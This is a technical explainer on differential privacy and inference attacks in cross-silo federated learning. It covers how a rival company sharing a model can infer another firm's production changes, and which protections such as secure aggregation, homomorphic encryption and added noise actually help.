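Each silo gets its guarantee by training locally with a method called DP-SGD. At every step, it draws a random batch, computes and clips a gradient for each record, adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, and then updates the parameters. The update it sends is already noisy, and nothing done with it afterwards can weaken the guarantee. A hospital therefore does not need to trust the server or the other hospitals to add noise. It also uses the same privacy budget whether it trains alone or takes part in FL, because its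 budget depends only on how often it uses its own records.

This changes the case for collaborating. Suppose $K$ hospitals each want to estimate a local average, and their true averages differ from one another with variance $\tau^2$. A hospital's own estimate has an error variance of $\sigma_{\text{loc}}^2$, which comes from having few patients and from the privacy noise. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the expected squared error is

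$$\text{alone: } \sigma_{\text{loc}}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{shared average: } \frac{\sigma_{\text{loc}}^2}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\tau^2$$

The shared average is better exactly when $\sigma_{\text{loc}}^2 > \tau^2$. Take ten hospitals with $\tau^2 = 1$. If $\sigma_{\text{loc}}^2$ is 0.25 without privacy noise, a hospital's error is 0.25 alone and 0.925 with the shared average, so it does better alone. If privacy noise raises $\sigma_{\text{loc}}^2$ to 4, the errors are 4 and 1.3, so it does better by joining. Averaging reduces the hospitals' independent noise, so the stricter their privacy, the more each hospital gains from joining.

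A hospital can do better still by combining its own estimate with the others'. In mean-regularised multi-task learning, each silo keeps its own model $w_k$, and training adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_k - \bar{w}\rVert^2$ for distance from the silos' average model $\bar{w}$. With $\lambda = 0$ every silo trains alone, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls the models closer together. In the simple example, the best value is $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{loc}}^2/\tau^2 = 4$, which gives the hospital's own estimate a weight of 28 percent and the average of the other nine 72 percent, and reduces the error to 1.12.

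Liu and colleagues tested the method on real and simulated silos, including data from 23 roadside sensors, used to classify passing vehicles, and from 139 secondary schools, used to predict exam results. It usually did at least as well as both training alone and plain averaging, but it beat both by a useful margin only at privacy levels near $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for the sensors and $\varepsilon = 6$ for the schools. Under very strict privacy, plain averaging did best. Brain scans from nine scanners differed so much between scanners that training alone was usually best.

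The comparison leaves out the privacy loss from choosing $\lambda$ by trying several values on private data. In the worst case, trying ten values and keeping the best multiplies $\varepsilon$ by ten. A procedure that randomises the number of attempts increases $\varepsilon$ much less, but in some of the paper's simulations even that increase outweighed the whole benefit of the blend. *DP-Hype* (2025) proposes a private way for silos to search for such settings together.

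Record-level DP does not cover the silo, and it does not fully cover anyone with more than one record. One of the paper's datasets contains head movements of 38 people wearing Google Glass, recorded to detect when they were eating, and each wearer counts as a silo. Record-level DP protects a single snippet of movement, but not the fact that a particular wearer eats at odd hours, which is visible across hundreds of snippets. Each silo also has to add the noise correctly, and a hospital that makes a mistake exposes its own patients.

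### One patient in several hospitals

A guarantee for one record gives some protection to several, through a property called group privacy. If a procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for one record, then for any $k$ records it is

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)\text{-differentially private}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a patient with five records has $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta \approx 0.003$, which is still some protection, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records grows. *ULDP-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) calculates the effect for a typical training run of 100,000 steps with $\delta$ fixed at $10^{-5}$. A record-level $\varepsilon$ of 2.85 becomes about 2,100 for a person with 32 records and 11,400 for a person with 64. These are upper bounds and may not be the tightest possible, but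 even an $\varepsilon$ of 210 would give no meaningful guarantee.

A person loses less privacy when their records are spread across several hospitals than when they are all in one. Suppose each hospital adds plain Gaussian noise and guarantees $\rho = 0.1$ per record, which is about $\varepsilon = 2.2$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If a man has one record in each of five hospitals, the noise in each is independent and his losses add up to $\rho = 0.5$, or $\varepsilon \approx 5.3$. If all five records are in one hospital, they can shift its sum five times as far as one record can. The loss grows with the square of that shift, so it reaches $\rho = 2.5$, or $\varepsilon \approx 13$.

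The man's hospitals cannot easily tell him his total, because each would need to know which of the others have treated him and what $\varepsilon$ they chose. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) deals with secrets that depend on the combination of a person's records across silos. For example, visits to a kidney clinic and a transplant centre may reveal more together than separately. The paper defines neighbouring datasets so that one person's records can be added to or removed from every silo at once.

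Kato and colleagues had already built a training method around this kind of neighbour. They first considered a simple approach, in which each silo clips its whole update and adds noise. But one person may have records in every silo and so affect every update. The noise on the sum therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of silos, and the noise on the average stays at $\sigma C$ however many hospitals join. At $\sigma = 5$ that is $5C$, so hiding one patient takes ten times as much noise as hiding one of ten hospitals.

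Their better method, ULDP-AVG, works patient by patient. In each round:

1. Each hospital computes a separate update for each of its patients, from that patient's records alone.
2. It clips each update to length $C$ and multiplies it by a weight. For any one patient, the weights across all the hospitals sum to 1.
3. It adds up its patients' updates and adds its share of the noise.
4. The server combines the hospitals' totals with secure aggregation.

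A woman with six records in hospital A, three in B and one in C might have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Her three contributions together then have a length of at most $C$, no matter how many records she has. The noise only has to mask a contribution of that length, so with 1,000 patients and $\sigma = 5$ it is about $0.005\,C$ per patient. The hospitals are still the clients, but privacy now depends on the number of patients.

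Weights proportional to the number of records a patient has at each hospital train a better model than equal weights, especially if most of those records are at one hospital. Computing these weights requires each patient's total record count across all hospitals, which the hospitals should not reveal to each other. Kato and colleagues wrote a cryptographic protocol that applies the weights without showing anyone these counts.

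The experiments covered credit card fraud, handwritten digits, heart disease and breast cancer, with four to six silos in the main comparisons. The method came much closer than the simple approach to the accuracy of training without privacy, though a gap remained. Converting record-level guarantees through group privacy sometimes gave more accurate models, but usually with a very large $\varepsilon$. The conversion was a reasonable choice when people had only one or two records each and the datasets were large.

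The new method performed poorly with only 100 people who each had images of just two digits, because an update from such a narrow sample points in a misleading direction. The problem was much smaller with 10,000 people.

The datasets did not identify which records belonged to the same person in different silos, so the researchers assigned records to imaginary people, either evenly or with a few people holding many. The results could change depending on how much patients overlap between real hospitals. The method also assumes that the hospitals have already matched their patients and use common identifiers. As in vertical FL, the matching itself can reveal information, in this case which other hospitals a patient has visited. The cryptography is also slow. It takes longer as the number of patients or parameters grows, and Kato and colleagues leave networks with millions of parameters to future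 work.

Much other research still avoids the problem by assuming that each person's data sits with only one client. *DP-Hype* makes this assumption, as does *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024), in which each patient chooses an $\varepsilon$ and the hospital uses the records of cautious patients less often. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) aims to enforce personal budgets for both records and people.

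### The dilemma for rival companies

For companies that compete, neither of the usual units seems to work. The argument has four premises:

1. Record-level DP does not protect facts about a company as a whole.
2. Those facts are what a company most wants to hide from its rivals.
3. Client-level DP protects them.
4. With few companies, client-level DP also hides most of what the partners hoped to learn from one another.

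If all four hold, the companies can have a useful model or keep their secrets, but no choice of unit gives them both.

Premise 1 is almost a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a supplier wants two manufacturers, C1 and C2, to train a common model, and 3,000 of the 10,000 parts in C1's data are a new component. Publishing that count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5.16 would satisfy record-level DP with $\rho \approx 0.019$, or $\varepsilon$ just under 1, which is strong privacy by most standards. Yet the noise typically shifts the share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so C2 would learn that the new component makes up 30 percent of C1's data. Rangwala and colleagues write that a proportion of this kind belongs to the dataset as a whole and is "not controlled by a guarantee over individual records".

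Training a model does not involve publishing counts, and a real model might not reveal the share. If it does, record-level DP still holds, because its guarantee does not cover the share.

Record-level noise still gives some protection to a product at the prototype stage, when it is most secret. If C1 has made only five prototypes, the group privacy loss for all five together is $25 \times 0.019 \approx 0.47$, or $\varepsilon \approx 5$. That protection is gone once production starts. Distinguishing a 30 percent share from a 29 percent share means detecting a change in 100 records, for which the loss is $\rho \approx 188$.

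C1 could also protect any 100 records as well as it now protects one. That takes 100 times the noise and blurs the share by about five percentage points, so C2 could no longer tell 30 percent from 29 but could still tell it from 10. In training, the noise would do as much damage as ordinary record-level noise on a dataset of only 100 parts. A company with ten million records could easily tolerate this, but C1 probably could not. Group privacy therefore lets a company choose a group of any size between one record and its whole dataset, but larger groups need more noise.

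Whether premise 2 holds depends on the industry. The share of a lender's loans that go bad is sensitive, and no single loan reveals it. For a drug company, one record may describe a promising molecule that nobody else knows about. Record-level DP is designed to hide that molecule, provided it does not appear in hundreds of records.

Premise 3 holds in the relevant sense, with two qualifications. First, the partners know that C1 has joined, so the guarantee has to cover replacing C1's data with any other data, which needs the doubled noise. Second, no noise on C1's update can hide what a rival could infer from other sources. Rangwala and colleagues modelled this for silos grouped by region, where each silo's secret is the share of one class in its data, to the nearest 5 percent. Learning the secret completely would take about 3.2 bits of information. An observer with all the other silos' data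 would already have up to 1.2 of those bits, mostly from the first neighbour in the same region. The updates added at most 0.04 bits. A lender whose rival works in the same towns therefore has less to hide than it may think, so client-level DP can protect less of its information.

Premise 4 varies the most, and the same limit on information explains why. Under client-level DP with loss $\rho$, the updates can reveal at most $1.44\rho$ bits in total about one company's dataset, beyond what the other companies' data already reveal. The limit covers secrets and useful knowledge alike. If only C1 and C2 train together, anything C1 gains from the model has to come from C2's data. At the setting Rangwala and colleagues used, C1 could gain at most 0.04 bits, while the answer to one yes-or-no question can take a whole bit. Raising the limit to 14 bits takes $\rho = 10$, or $\varepsilon \approx 31$,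 which is a very weak guarantee. For two companies, then, the premise is almost true by definition.

With 96 silos, each silo revealed equally little, and the model still learned to classify images because all the silos held evidence about the same question and their small contributions added up. Client-level DP therefore lets a model learn things that many companies' data show, such as what a worn bearing usually sounds like, but suppresses what only one company's data show. If only C2 has seen a certain rare defect, a model that detects it must depend on C2's data, which C2's guarantee is meant to prevent. Yet rare defects may be the main reason a company wants partners.

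Ten companies are much closer to two than to 96. For the same guarantee, they would have several times the noise of the 96 silos, and the 96-silo experiment worked only with a frozen public model and a final layer of 66 parameters. If the ten want to train a large network together, premise 4 holds for them too. Raising $\varepsilon$ until the model can learn C2's rare defect also removes the guarantee that it will not learn what C2 has started to produce, because the same $\varepsilon$ covers both.

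## What a competitor can learn from a shared model

Two manufacturers that train a model together without a formal privacy guarantee may still keep their data private from each other in practice. That depends on how strongly one company's data affect the model, and on whether the other company can separate that effect from everything else that influenced the model.

### A fellow client as the attacker

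Brunner and Montuoro's threat model involves the vendor S and its customers C1 and C2. Besides its predictive devices, S supplies the system that checks finished components for defects. Scrapping a component is expensive, so S proposes a model that uses the process readings to predict faults while the component is still on the machine. Each manufacturer trains on its own logs, with the readings as inputs and the later quality check as the label, and S averages the results.

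The attacker is C2, not S. C2 is honest-but-curious, and it needs no illicit access because S sends it the global model in every round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, distinguishes clients, who can inspect the model in each round they join, from people who get only the finished version. C2 joins every round, so it can watch the model change. It also knows the trade and its partners, and has data much like C1's.

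C2 wants to know about C1 as a company: whether it has started making something new, how many components it makes, how many are faulty, and when any of this changes. When C1 begins making a new component, its defect rate may rise for a while because its staff lack experience with it. A small process improvement may lower the rate. C1 would want to keep either change secret at first.

C2 has good reasons to follow the protocol. False updates could spoil a model that it wants to use. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, add that the other parties can detect or prevent active attacks, and that the damage to a company's reputation could outweigh the value of what it learned. A passive attack is much safer for C2. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*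 (2026) explains that a server that checks the size and direction of a passive attacker's updates finds nothing unusual. C2 can save every model and analyze it later on its own computers.

Research on curious clients mostly concerns individual records. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) also assumes a trusted server and honest-but-curious clients, but its attackers want to reconstruct the other participants' data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) considers a client that manipulates its updates for the same purpose. C2 would gain little from a reconstructed log entry for one of C1's components, unless that component was a prototype.

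### Company secrets and personal privacy

Brunner and Montuoro say in a footnote that "intellectual property protection" would describe their subject better than "privacy", because their work concerns companies and not individuals, but they keep "privacy" to match the existing literature. That literature tends to leave out company secrets. For example, Huang and colleagues, in their 2022 overview of cross-silo FL, discuss only membership inference and reconstruction as privacy attacks, although many of the clients they consider are companies.

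*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) separates the two kinds of harm by whom the information is about. Membership inference exposes the people in a dataset, while inferring how a competitor's sales divide among its products exposes the competitor that owns the data.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) plays down property inference because general facts about a dataset can hardly reveal anything private about a particular person in it, and at worst embarrass whoever made the model. This is a fair argument about people, and C1's defect rate is nobody's personal information, but for C1 the embarrassment is the whole problem. The paper makes an exception for federated learning where a client's data concern only one or a few people, such as health measurements on a smartphone. A property of that dataset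 is also a property of the phone's owner, so confidentiality and personal privacy largely coincide there.

Different laws protect personal data and company secrets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about identifiable people, so it would cover machine logs that show who was on shift, but not a defect rate. Trade secret law is the closest equivalent for companies. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is not generally known and is valuable because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year has similar conditions.

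Trade secret law protects C1 poorly here, because both statutes allow some reverse engineering. Under the directive, a company may study an object that it lawfully possesses unless a legal duty forbids it, and C2 lawfully possesses the global model. C1 would therefore want a contract that bans such analysis, but it would still have to detect any breach. Competition law might matter too, since it restricts rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information such as production volumes. A model that revealed C1's volumes to C2 could interest a competition authority even if neither company complained.

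### Subtracting one's own share

The toy example with clients A, B and C showed that a client can subtract its own contribution from a total. Brunner and Montuoro give their attacker this ability too. With equal weights, the global model $w_{t+1}$ is the plain average of the $n$ clients' models. C2 receives it from the server, and it also knows its own model, $w^{C2}_{t+1}$. It can therefore compute the average of everyone else's models:

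$$\frac{n\,w_{t+1} - w^{C2}_{t+1}}{n-1}$$

With $n = 2$ clients, C2 can recover C1's model exactly by computing $2w_{t+1} - w^{C2}_{t+1}$. If C2 sent 1.4 for some parameter and the average came back as 1.7, C1 must have sent 2.0. With ten clients and the same two numbers, C2 gets the average of the other nine companies' values, (17 − 1.4)/9 ≈ 1.73. If C1's value then rises by 0.9 and the others stay the same, this average rises by only 0.1.

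C2 needs to know how many clients took part, which Brunner and Montuoro reasonably assume of an industrial project. If the server weights clients by their number of records, C2 also needs the weights. Let $p$ be C2's share of the records in a federation of two. Then

$$w^{C1}_{t+1} = w^{C2}_{t+1} + \frac{w_{t+1} - w^{C2}_{t+1}}{1-p}$$

C2 knows everything on the right-hand side except $p$, so if the weights are hidden, it has to guess only one number, however many parameters the model has. C2 could try several values and see which gives a model that works. From the right value, it could also work out how many records C1 has, which is the production volume in a factory that logs every component.

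In a federation of two clients, C1 and C2, even with secure aggregation, C2 sees everything about C1 that a curious server would see in plain federated learning, so C2 can use attacks designed for servers.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives upper limits on how much the sum of the clients' updates can reveal about one client's data. For FedSGD, the limit shrinks as the number of clients grows. In the experiments, the leak grew with the number of training rounds, which is a problem for companies that join every round.

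The extra clients have to be independent, though. If two of three rivals secretly pool their models, they can subtract both from the shared model to recover the third company's, and the server could not detect this from the messages it receives.

### Detecting a change in production

C1's exact model is only a list of numbers, so C2 still has to infer something about C1 from it. Brunner and Montuoro tested whether C2 could use the model to tell when C1's production had changed.

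The paper assumes that manufacturers train on recent data and replace it periodically. A new batch normally has the same distribution as the last, so replacing the data should not change the model much. If C1 has changed its production, the distribution changes too. The paper considers shifts in which the mix of inputs or labels changes but the relationship between them stays the same. For example, faulty components may become more common while a given reading still means the same thing. The paper excludes cases in which the same readings come to mean something different, because the joint model would then fail for at least one participant and everyone would notice.

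C1 could check for a shift before sending its update. If its test data are old and the shift is large, the model's error on them will rise, and C1 can withhold the update. This check misses smaller shifts, and it may miss even a large one if C1 refreshes its test data along with its training data.

C2's usual check is the validation loss, which measures the model's error on records kept out of training. Brunner and Montuoro looked for something more sensitive, in three places:

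- *Weights.* C2 compares the model's parameters in one round with those of the round before.
- *Internal representations.* It feeds the same test records to successive models and compares the numbers that each layer produces.
- *Gradients.* It approximates these by subtracting one round's parameters from the previous round's, and compares successive differences.

They measured each comparison in three ways. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. If the model moves by (3, 1) in one round and (3, 1.2) in the next, the similarity is 0.998. If the second move is (3, −1) instead, the similarity is 0.8, although the model has moved just as far as in the first round. Procrustes distance, as the paper defines it, is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Central moment discrepancy compares their averages, spreads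 and higher statistics.

The method always lags by a round, because the global model that C2 receives reflects what the others trained on in the round before.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the researchers trained one network, without federation, for 20 passes over 6,700 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At pass 11 they replaced the images with a set in which 80% of the digits were even, up from about 50%. The change was visible in every combination of signal and measure, though less clearly in the weights than in the other two signals. It was not visible in the validation loss. Later layers generally reacted more than earlier ones.

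They then set up two-client federations using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Census (US census records). The image network had 1.2 million parameters and the census network had 3,600. Both clients started with the same mix of data. About halfway through training, one client's labels shifted, and the researchers repeated this with shifts of different sizes. For each signal and for the validation loss, they drew a straight line through the preceding rounds, extended it to the round of the shift, and measured how far the actual value was from the line.

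On both image datasets, only severe shifts noticeably affected the loss, but even fairly subtle ones changed the gradients. Subtle shifts sometimes changed the gradients more than severe ones, so C2 could not have reliably judged the size of a shift from them. On the census data, the internal representations worked best for detecting shifts. They changed steadily more as the shift grew, so C2 could have estimated its size. The loss also changed slightly.

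The last experiment increased the number of clients. For the images, the split went from roughly even to 70–30. The table gives the set-up for MNIST, and its last column is calculated with the subtraction formula.

| Clients | Clients whose data shifted | Images per client | Weight of the shifted clients after C2 subtracts its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6,700 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4,400 | 1/2 |
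| 5 | 1 | 2,600 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,300 | 1/3 |

Brunner and Montuoro conclude that the shifts were clearly visible even in the hardest setting. They also conclude that the attack works with the number of clients you would expect in industry, but not with thousands.

The result for ten clients is weaker than it sounds because three of them shifted in the same way at the same time. The shifted clients had more combined weight in the average than in the five-client test, so by that measure the ten-client test was easier. Random fluctuations also partly cancel in an average of nine clients, so three shifted clients among them should stand out about as much as a single rival in a federation of two, other things being equal. One shifted client among the nine would stand out only a third as much. The paper did not test that case, which would apply if C1 alone had launched a product.

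### How much C2 could rely on this

The experiments are good evidence that, with two to five clients, a competitor can notice changes that ordinary monitoring misses. It is less certain that a real competitor could act on such a signal.

The researchers knew which round to look at. A real attacker would have to watch every round, and the paper does not report how often that would produce false alarms. The best combination of signal and measure also differed between datasets, and an attacker who cannot see C1's data would have to choose a combination in advance. The attacker could prepare by simulating shifts in its own data, which should be similar to C1's.

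The shifts in the experiments were sudden. On the census data, the model took some rounds to settle, which also disturbed the signals. Brunner and Montuoro suggest that an attacker could still recognise a shift because it appears as an abrupt spike. But a factory may introduce a new component over several months, and the resulting gradual change could look much like ordinary training. C1 might mix new data in slowly to hide a shift.

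All the clients began with the same mix of data, unlike real companies. The networks were small, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work. They tested no defences, although they expect adding noise to be relevant. Each result is an average over three runs.

C2 would learn little about what had changed, even from a reliable signal. An increase in defects might come from a new product, a worn tool or a bad delivery of steel.

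### Finding out what changed

Property inference can supply some of the missing content. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes the original form of property inference as a test of whether a subgroup makes up a share $t_0$ or a larger share $t_1$ of the training data. When $t_0 = 0$, the test is whether the subgroup occurs at all, which is what C2 would want to know about a new product.

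*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker that has examples with and without the property it is looking for. In each round, the attacker computes updates from both kinds of example and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of updates apart. It then subtracts its own update from the total and runs the classifier on the remainder. For example, if C2 already makes ceramic brake discs, it has the data to recognise when C1 starts making them. If C1 starts making a product that nobody has made before, C2 has no such examples and may learn only that something has changed.

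Melis and colleagues inferred properties that had little to do with the model's task. Two parties trained a network to tell men from women in photographs, and the attacker could tell which of the other party's batches showed people with sunglasses, with a perfect AUC. In another test, the two parties trained a network to detect young adults. Photographs of people of the same sex appeared in the other party's data at step 500 and disappeared at step 1,500, and the attacker's scores clearly showed both changes.

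In those tests the parties exchanged an update after every small batch, which reveals more than FedAvg does. Under FedAvg with three and five participants, the attacker could tell whether photographs of a particular person made up 80 percent of a participant's data for only two of the four people it looked for. In a separate test without FedAvg, the attack's AUC for image tasks was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined after that.

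Melis and colleagues also found that the lower layers of a network grouped photographs by properties unrelated to the task, while the upper layers grouped them by label. This fits Brunner and Montuoro's finding that upper layers reacted more, since their experiment shifted the labels. If the pattern holds for industrial models, C2 would probably find signs of a change in C1's defect rate in the upper layers and signs of a new material in the lower ones.

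A rival can learn something even without seeing the rounds. Zhang and colleagues had two parties train one model on their combined data, with encryption assumed to hide everything but the result, and let the attacker only query the finished model. The attacker first builds practice versions:

1. It trains 100 models on its own data plus invented partner data. In half of them the sensitive group makes up 33 percent of the partner's data, and in the other half 67 percent.
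2. It puts the same records to every model, up to 1,000 of them, and trains a classifier to tell from the answers which kind of model it is dealing with.
3. It puts those records to the real joint model and runs the classifier on the answers.

The attacker guessed correctly between 61 and 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It did best when it used a model that predicted education to infer whether the partner's customers mostly had high or low incomes. Removing income from the training data reduced the attacker's accuracy only to 96 percent, because other columns, such as occupation, contain much of the same information. When the attacker had to choose among five possible ratios of men to women, it was right about half the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

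Choosing between a third and two thirds is much easier than telling a defect rate of 3 percent from one of 4 percent. In tests with an artificial attribute, the attack did well when the attribute was related to what the model predicted, but usually did little better than guessing when it was related only to some of the other columns. C1's defect rate is the kind of attribute the attack did well on, since S's model predicts defects. The joint model was only 0.58 to 5.90 percent better than what the honest party could have trained alone, so a company might reasonably decide that the gain did not justify the leak.

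Language models can reveal such proportions more directly. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) further trained existing language models on doctor-patient conversations. They then prompted the models with a typical opening line, had them write many conversations, and counted how many had a given property, such as a female patient or a digestive disorder. This simple method was highly effective when the models had learned to write both sides of the conversation.

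A firm that trains a model with a competitor can estimate proportions in the competitor's data by subtracting its own contribution. Suppose two firms with equal amounts of data train a customer-service model together, and the text it writes suggests that 20 percent of the enquiries in the combined data are complaints. If one firm knows that its own share is 10 percent, it can conclude that its partner's is about 30 percent. With ten equal firms, it would learn only that the other nine average about 21 percent.

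With two clients, C2 can also use attacks designed for servers. In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimated the size and label mix of a client's dataset from the models the client sent. A competitor could have reasons to do the same. A retailer could infer how a rival's products sell, and a healthcare company could learn how common a disease is, stock up on the medicine and raise the price.

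Small datasets give noisier gradients than large ones. To estimate how much data a client has, Ma and colleagues' attacker trains a simulated client on similar public data, doubling or halving the amount until the size of its gradient matches the target's. The attacker then creates many simulated clients with this much data but different mixes of labels, trains them alongside the real project, and records how well each one recognises every label after each round. Models do worse on labels they have rarely seen, so a client's accuracy on each label over time reflects its mix. Finally, the attacker trains a model to infer the mix from these accuracies and applies it to the real client.

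If the attack were used against C1, its first step would estimate how many components C1 has made, and the remaining steps would estimate the share that were faulty. Ma and colleagues tested it on images and news articles, not factory logs. It also requires the target's own model from each round, which a rival has only in a federation of two. *Fed-Listing* (2026) presents a similar attack on neural networks that learn from graphs, again with the server as the attacker.

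### Finding out whose data changed

In larger groups, C2 may know that someone has started making ceramic discs but not who. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) relies on this uncertainty when it argues that secure aggregation prevents any leak from being traced to a particular participant in a cross-silo project. It also assumes that clients do not collude.

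The uncertainty disappears if the membership changes between rounds. Kerkouche and colleagues treat the rounds as a system of equations. The attacker knows who took part in each round but sees only the combined result. Suppose each client's influence on some feature of the model stays about the same from round to round. If A and B together contribute 5, B and C contribute 7, and A and C contribute 6, then A must contribute 2, B 3 and C 4. They used this method to identify which clients had trained on a particular record, even with secure aggregation. It applies to other properties too, though they did not test it on company secrets.

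When every company joins every round, the attacker sees only the same group's combined contribution each time and cannot separate it into individual ones. Cross-silo projects usually work this way, so reliable clients protect one another to some extent. The protection fails when someone drops out. If the total for A, B and C is normally 9 and falls to 5 in a round without C, then C's contribution was 4. Joining late exposes a company in the same way. Melis and colleagues started with two participants and let a third join at round 250 with photographs of one particular person. The attacker's score for that person immediately rose from about 0 to almost 1.

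If clients could see individual updates, removing the names would not restore the uncertainty. The attacker in *IntraShuffler* (2026) linked anonymous updates from the same client across rounds, because a client's data push the model in a distinctive direction from round to round.

Melis and colleagues note that linking a property to a participant generally takes outside information, such as knowing which participant is acquainted with the person in a photograph. Competitors can often make the link from what they know about the trade. C2 may know that only one of its nine partners has bought the furnace that ceramic discs require. Brunner and Montuoro add that C2 might not need to identify the participant. If the defect data suddenly change at one of the nine competitors, C2 may bring its own launch forward without knowing which one it was.

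## Which protections work against a competitor

The contract entitles C2 to the global model, so S sends it to C2 in every round. Hiding C1's updates therefore does little to protect C1 from C2, unless the method also changes what the model contains or how much of it C2 receives. Researchers designed most standard defences to protect against a curious server or an outsider.

*HIV-PrivFed*, a 2026 paper on federated models of HIV risk, warns that people often lump together encrypted connections, secure aggregation and record-level differential privacy (DP), although each hides something different. None of the three hides a company's defect rate from a partner. The table compares what a wider range of protections hides in a federation of a few rival companies.

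| Protection | Against the server's operator | Against a fellow client | Against an outsider with the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | None, since the server decrypts the updates | None | Only against eavesdropping |
| Secure aggregation | Shows only the total | Hides single updates, but with two clients the total gives them away | None |
| Homomorphic encryption | Can hide even the total | Same as secure aggregation | None |
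| Noise that hides a record | Hides records, if each company adds it | Hides records, not facts about the company | Hides records |
| Noise that hides a whole company | Strong, if each company adds it | Strong, but few partners can still learn much | Strong |
| Training inside a TEE, releasing only the final model | Strong unless the operator breaks the hardware | Hides the intermediate models | None |
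| Sharing only some layers | Hides the private layers | Hides the private layers | Hides the private layers |
| Offering predictions only | None, and the operator may also see live data | Hides the parameters, but predictions leak too | Same as for a fellow client |
| Fewer or later releases | None | Blurs the timing of changes | Blurs the timing of changes |

### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

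Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Averaging requires only addition, and the Paillier scheme provides it. In a toy version, everyone knows the number 15 but only the key holder knows its factors, 3 and 5. To encrypt a number $m$, a company picks a random $r$ that shares no factor with 15 and computes

$$c = 16^m \cdot r^{15} \bmod 225$$

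where 225 is 15 squared, and "mod" keeps only the remainder after division.

1. C1 encrypts 2 with $r = 2$ and sends 158.
2. C2 encrypts 3 with $r = 4$ and sends 154.
3. S multiplies the two and gets 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32.
4. The key holder raises 32 to the fourth power, because 4 is the smallest common multiple of 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. This cancels the random parts and leaves 76.
5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 5. Multiplying by 4 undoes the effect of the fourth power and gives 20, which leaves 5 after division by 15.

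The result is 2 + 3, and S never saw either number. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can find the factors.

The difficulty is who should hold the key. If S holds it, S can read every update. If C1 and C2 share it, C2 can read any message from C1 that it intercepts. Researchers therefore work on schemes in which each client has its own key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) justifies this work on the grounds that only the server has access to every individual update.

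*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) comes closer to the problem of rival companies. It cites their curiosity about each other's data as a reason for stronger protection, and it allows for dishonest clients as long as they cannot win a majority vote. But it still models the server as the honest-but-curious party.

Even with a perfect scheme, the clients still receive the average, because they need it to train the next round. Brunner and Montuoro therefore rule out homomorphic encryption as a defence against their attack. Practitioners seem to worry more about the coordinator. A data scientist at a financial company told Kuo and colleagues that people would eventually not want to trust a single party. Better cryptography could address that concern without protecting C1 from C2.

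### How many honest companies remain

When $k$ of $n$ clients pool what they know, secure aggregation hides a company only among the other $n - k$. That number has to be at least two, and in practice it should be larger. It is always one when there are only two clients, and it is also one if two of three clients collude, or nine of ten.

*Privacy-Preserving Model Aggregation for Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2023) points out that colluding clients can each send a model in which every parameter is zero, so that the total contains only the other clients' models, leaving the colluders nothing to subtract. Careful attackers would instead train honestly and subtract their own updates afterwards. This gives the same information, whereas sending zeros spoils the global model and somebody may notice.

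Common ownership can have the same effect as collusion. If four of ten brake manufacturers belong to one corporate group, the group can see the sum of the remaining six, and each further manufacturer it acquires reduces that number. The smallest federations may also be the ones that companies most want to form. One researcher whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed thought that two small competitors might collaborate against a larger one. Secure aggregation would not protect those two from each other.

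A federation can at least avoid adding to the risk. Comparing rounds with different participants can reveal one company's contribution, as Kerkouche and colleagues showed, so S could discard any round in which a company is missing. This would be impractical with phones but would waste few rounds with companies, which rarely drop out. S could also recruit customers who compete with neither C1 nor C2, such as a maker of dental implants, if their data are similar enough to be useful.

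### Noise that a company adds itself

C1 can add noise to its update before the update leaves the factory, and the amount it needs depends on whom it wants to hide from. In *DP-Hype*, each of $n$ clients adds noise with a variance of only $\sigma^2/n$, and a secure sum combines their contributions, so the total noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The paper's analysis assumes the attacker is on the server side.

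A fellow client has an advantage over the server, because it knows the noise it added and can subtract it. The noise that remains has variance $\sigma^2 (n-1)/n$. Since the privacy loss $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the variance, the loss to a fellow client is

$$\rho_{\text{client}} = \rho_{\text{server}} \cdot \frac{n}{n-1}$$

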